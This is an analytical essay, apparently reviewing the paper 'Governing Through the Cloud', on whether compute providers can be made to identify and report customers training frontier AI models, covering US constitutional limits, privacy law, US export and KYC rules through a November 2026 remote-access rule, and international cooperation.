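The Fourth Amendment restricts private companies only when they act as agents of the government. In United States v. Miller, an appeals court held that Google was not a government agent when it scanned for child abuse images, because the law required it to report such images but not to search for them. Lu thinks a duty to report training runs that a provider already knows about would be similarly safe from a Fourth Amendment challenge.

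The verification that Heim and colleagues propose is harder to defend in this way, since the law would require providers to look for violations. Its defenders would have to argue that usage data has no Fourth Amendment protection. That argument is strong for billing records but weaker for detailed chip measurements, which some providers don't collect. Such measurements can also reveal more than they seem to. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used physical signals to recover the structure and weights of models.

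An automated flag may not be enough for officials to open a file without a warrant. Appeals courts disagree on whether they can do so when no employee has examined the file first.

The First Amendment limits the government's power to force companies to speak. Courts usually let it require companies to disclose plain facts, and Lu expects this to include the date and size of a training run. A requirement to judge whether a model could help criminals would be more open to challenge, because the provider would have to give an opinion. Lu's strongest objection is to forcing a provider to write software that defeats its own encryption. Some courts have treated code as speech, and such an order would make the provider contradict its promises to customers. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted help unlocking an iPhone, but the FBI unlocked the phone another way and the court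 never settled the question. Other legal scholars argue that purely functional code isn't protected speech, so this part of Lu's case is less certain.

Heim and colleagues call direct access to customers' code and data unacceptable, and they don't propose a backdoor. They respond to privacy concerns by saying that the scheme would be narrow in scope and would rely mostly on metadata that providers already have. They add that laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protect individuals more strictly than companies.

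This is a good answer to the fear of mass surveillance, but it doesn't settle whether providers may reuse billing data. A customer that lets its provider count chip-hours for an invoice hasn't obviously agreed to their use as evidence. Even corporate accounts contain employees' names, email addresses and IP addresses, which the GDPR protects. Heim and colleagues say that every use of personal data needs a legal basis and that terms of service should explain how providers use their measurements, but they don't identify a legal basis for using billing data as evidence. Lu notes that US courts disagree on whether accepting terms of service counts as consent to a search.

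Companies also have secrets to protect from their providers. Google rents compute to Anthropic while competing with it, and would benefit from knowing when Anthropic starts a large training run and how big it is. Google can probably infer some of this already, but it would know much more if the law required it to classify Anthropic's workloads and keep the results. Heim and colleagues call for strict internal policies on such data, but don't explain how to keep it from the provider's own AI researchers.

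## How have governments used compute providers, and where does their reach end?

The United States had already begun to give compute providers some of these duties when "Governing Through the Cloud" appeared. The paper uses the United States as its case study, and most government attempts since then have also been American.

Executive Order 14110 required owners of the largest computing clusters, including compute providers, to tell the government where the clusters were and how much computing power they had. It also told the Commerce Department to write rules requiring US providers to report any foreign customer that trained a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. American developers had to report their own training runs, without their providers' involvement.

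### Checking every foreign customer

The rules the department proposed in January 2024 went far beyond AI. In *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, combined the AI order with an older one, Executive Order 13984. President Trump had signed that order in January 2021 to make it harder for foreign hackers to rent American servers anonymously. Every US IaaS provider would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer, whatever the customer rented.

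The provider would ask all its customers for a name, address, means and source of payment, email address and telephone number, and would record the IP addresses they used. It would use this information to work out which customers were foreign, then verify their identities by a procedure it designed itself. If the customer was a company, the provider would also have to identify its beneficial owners, which the proposal defined as individuals who exercise substantial control over the company or own at least 25% of it. If five partners owned equal shares, none would reach 25%, and the provider would have to judge who had "substantial control", a term on which the bureau was still asking for comments.

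Under Egan and Heim's 2023 scheme, providers would have collected more information, but from far fewer customers. Egan and Heim suggest collecting proof of incorporation and lists of directors and board members. A provider would then watch for warning signs, such as funding from an unclear source or a request for much more compute than today's leading models need.

The 2024 proposal covered even free trials and services that are useless for training a frontier model, such as the networks that keep copies of websites close to their visitors. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, told the department it had "grave concerns" about customers' privacy and national security.

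ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) argued that providers would have to verify the identity of American customers as well as foreign ones, because a foreign hacker could otherwise claim to be American. Staff would have to check identity documents by hand in many languages, and the stored copies would attract thieves. Serious attackers would get around the checks with stolen cards, shell companies or accounts bought from people who had already passed. ITIF gave the example of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group that used valid accounts and kept its access to some victims' networks for at least five years.

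These objections are strong against a rule that covers anyone who rents a server, but weaker against one limited to frontier AI, because a customer couldn't rent 38,000 H100s for three months with a stolen credit card. Shell companies remain a problem at any scale, though. ITIF also objected that foreign companies don't want the US government to know what they are training and may choose a provider from another country. This objection applies mainly to large customers.

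Heim and colleagues leave aside the wider identity checks and defend only the part that concerns frontier AI. But they wanted to go further than the government by including American developers. An American company could just as well develop a dangerous model, and officials could have compared the company's own reports with its provider's records.

The president could not easily order this. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act gives the government broad control over dealings with foreigners, but only during a declared national emergency. The Defense Production Act lets it demand information from American companies, but that falls short of continuous checking. Heim and colleagues therefore expected that Congress would need to pass a new law. The need for a new law probably also explains much of the later pattern, since an administration that wants to act quickly already has powers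 over foreign customers.

### What survived after 2024

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, which removed the legal basis for the requirements to report clusters and foreign training runs. The identity checks rested on Trump's own 2021 order, which the revocation left in place, so the Commerce Department could still have finalized them. It doesn't seem to have done so. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the proposal as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which is based on a copy from March 2025.

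California came closest to covering American customers. SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in August 2024, would have applied to operators of clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. Whenever a customer, American or foreign, wanted enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity and purpose, assess whether the customer meant to train such a model, keep records for seven years, and be able to shut down the customer's work promptly. These requirements match most of what "Governing Through the Cloud" proposes for record keeping and enforcement, and some of what it proposes for verification.

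Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be as dangerous. He did not single out the customer checks, but his objection applies to any scheme with a high compute threshold, including the one in "Governing Through the Cloud".

The state laws that followed regulate developers. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but neither requires compute providers to check their customers. Google and Meta, which own data centers, are covered only as model developers. The EU's AI Act also requires the developer to notify regulators when a model's training compute passes 10^25 operations.

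Customer checks have lasted longer in export controls. In October 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* let the government approve trusted foreign data centers to receive advanced chips. According to a summary on JD Supra, these data centers didn't need a separate licence for each shipment if they accepted extra obligations. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have built a worldwide licensing system around such approvals. Industry and US allies protested, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

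In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for applications to export certain chips to China. One condition is that the final recipient must use "rigorous" KYC procedures to stop prohibited parties from using the chips remotely. The US government thus relies on companies in China to screen their own customers, and it has little leverage over them beyond their wish to buy more chips.

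### The November 2026 rule

The US Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that export controls did not cover providing computing capacity over a network. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that until November 2026, US export controls did not stop a foreign data center from renting chips to a Chinese company, even if shipping those chips to China required a licence. Egan and Heim had worried about this gap in 2023.

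The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.)

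The rule restricts the renting of compute by requiring licences for chips. A company needs a licence to export advanced chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if it knows they are going to a data center that will provide a significant volume of compute to certain customers. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Officials decide each application on its merits. If a data center takes on such a customer after receiving the chips, its owner or operator needs a licence at that point.

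Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100's TPP is about 15,800 at 16 bits, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. At 34% utilisation, those chips would perform about 2 × 10^24 operations in 90 days. That is one-fiftieth of the 10^26 operations in Executive Order 14110, which the same chips would need more than 12 years to reach.

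The threshold is well below the frontier, but 760 H100s are enough to train a capable model. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took 2.79 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. On 760 H800s, that would take about five months.

An operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's compute across several of its own sites, because the rule adds up the compute in "linked data centers", meaning facilities that share resources and balance their workloads as one. It is less clear whether the rule also adds up the compute of different customers. Wiley Rein describes the threshold as applying to compute for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster describes it as applying to compute for "companies". On the second reading, ten unrelated Chinese start-ups with 100 H100s each would put a data center over the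 threshold. Morrison Foerster advises companies to address how compute is added up when they comment on the rule. Comments are due by 19 January 2027.

A Chinese developer could also rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected providers. A training run of 10^26 operations in 90 days would take more than 50 providers, which is hardly practical, but a run of 6 × 10^24 operations would take only four. A company that only wants to answer users' requests doesn't need its chips to work together at all.

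Data centers and chip exporters must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed countries. This goes further than the 25% test of 2024. If a Chinese investor held 10% of a company in Singapore, the company would probably not count as Chinese under the headquarters test, but the data center would still have to find out about the investor. A provider can't protect itself by not asking, because "knowledge" in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness from a company's deliberate avoidance of the facts.

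The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. The bureau exempts these systems because it considers them a smaller threat to national security. The exemption makes the rule harder to apply. A provider can find a customer's headquarters and number of chips in ordinary business records, but to determine whether the chips run a recommender system, it must either trust the customer or classify the workload. The classifiers that researchers have tested mostly distinguish training from other work, but recommender systems also need training.

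Data centers that already provided this much compute to such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also contains claims, which Morrison Foerster calls contestable, about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were legal. Data centers that relied on the bureau's earlier advice have reason to contest those claims.

### Headquarters and safety

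The November rule and "Governing Through the Cloud" both start from the customer's identity and the amount of compute it can use, though this isn't evidence that the paper influenced the rule. Heim and colleagues want to find the developers whose models could be most dangerous, wherever they come from, while the rule selects customers by where they have their headquarters. A provider now needs a licence to serve a Chinese company that runs a harmless translation service on 800 H100s in Malaysia, but the rule doesn't apply to an American company that trains a far more powerful model. Whether anybody has tested either model for dangerous abilities makes no difference under the rule.

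The rule doesn't seem to cover data centers inside the United States either, because chips used there aren't exported. The 2024 proposal, by contrast, covered American providers but not their foreign subsidiaries. Providers would have had to identify a Chinese customer renting chips in Virginia, but perhaps not one renting from an American company's subsidiary in Malaysia.

Egan and Heim argued in 2023 against a complete ban on Chinese access to the cloud. They expected US companies to lose market share while China concentrated on its own chips or found access elsewhere. They were not worried about small numbers of rented chips, and preferred to restrict only companies on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organisations that need special licences. The November rule is milder than a ban because it permits small amounts of compute and lets providers apply to supply more. But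 it applies to every company headquartered in China, and if officials refuse most applications, the effects that Egan and Heim predicted are likely to follow.

### Moving to another country

Providers' duties usually come from the law of the country where they are based or own data centers, so a customer that dislikes those duties can look for a provider elsewhere. Heim and colleagues accept that rules in one country alone could push honest customers and the riskiest projects into places with less oversight. Nobody has good evidence on how many AI companies would relocate, and Heim and colleagues call for research on this.

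Controls on chips are harder to escape than controls on providers. The November rule applies to data centers "wherever located", and Morrison Foerster notes that it covers US chips even when they are built into foreign equipment. A customer that moves from a provider in Singapore to one in the Gulf is still using controlled chips. The Commerce Department has also warned of import restrictions or tighter chip controls for countries that tolerate evasion. It now requires licences to export advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. US-owned companies are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. Smugglers can still evade chip controls, and the controls don't cover chips made without American technology.

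Providers that stay where they are may face contradictory laws. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets authorities demand data from American providers even when it is stored abroad. ITIF says that France and other EU countries have used this power to justify rules that shut American companies out of parts of their cloud markets, and it expects reports on foreign AI training to cause the same reaction. Heim and colleagues add that the US and Chinese governments would both have strong reasons to misuse any access to AI companies' secrets. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, for instance, obliges Chinese companies to assist the intelligence services.

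Personal data is another source of conflict. The European Court of Justice has struck down two agreements for sending it from the EU to the United States because they did not protect Europeans' privacy well enough. The EU's General Court rejected a challenge to their replacement in September 2025, but the challenger appealed. In its 2024 proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that foreign privacy law either didn't protect the information it wanted or contained a suitable exemption. This view was optimistic, since the GDPR protects much of the information the rule would have required.

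Many countries host little AI compute. Their developers rent from data centers abroad, and their regulators can't inspect those data centers or order them to cut off a customer. American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so a scheme based on providers gives the US government far more power than any other government. Heim and colleagues note that India, Japan and the United Kingdom were exploring ways to build more of their own. Domestic capacity would give these countries providers to regulate, but it might also make them less interested in common rules.

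### Getting governments to cooperate

"Governing Through the Cloud" proposes that a provider report to the government of the customer's country. Amazon, for example, would report on a German developer to a German authority, which would share some of the information with the United States. This could avoid much of the conflict over European data, and countries without data centers would learn what their developers were doing abroad. It would work only if the customer's government had an office that could use the reports and were willing to pass on bad news about a national champion. It would not help when the customer's government is itself the concern, as China's is for the United States.

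Heim and colleagues also suggest a body like the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989 to fight money laundering. The FATF publishes 40 recommendations, which member countries turn into national law. It has no police or courts, but it lists the countries that fail to carry out the recommendations, and banks elsewhere then examine customers from those countries more closely. A similar body for compute could agree on a common threshold and a common definition of beneficial ownership, so that a customer would gain less by moving to a provider in another country.

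However, most governments want to stop money laundering and terrorism, and they disagree much more about the dangers of AI. Heim and colleagues expect some governments to offer loose rules to attract investment, as Ireland has done with low corporate taxes. The FATF's lists matter partly because banks need access to the American financial system. A list of countries with poor oversight of compute would need a comparable penalty.

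Heim and colleagues suggest withholding chips as that penalty. Under their "club approach", the United States and its allies would sell the most advanced chips only to countries that supervise compute providers properly. They acknowledge that this could damage American chip companies. The AI Diffusion Rule came closest to testing the idea by tying access to chips worldwide to US conditions, but it was abandoned before anyone enforced it. The November 2026 rule attaches a narrower condition, on Chinese customers, and the administration has supported it so far.

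Other governments would have to believe that the conditions will last. Between January 2025 and November 2026, the United States announced a worldwide licensing system, abandoned it, relaxed its policy on exports to China and then restricted remote access from China. A country deciding whether to pass a law on compute providers in return for chips could reasonably doubt that the next administration would honour the bargain. The offer also becomes less attractive if China or anyone else can supply chips that are good enough.
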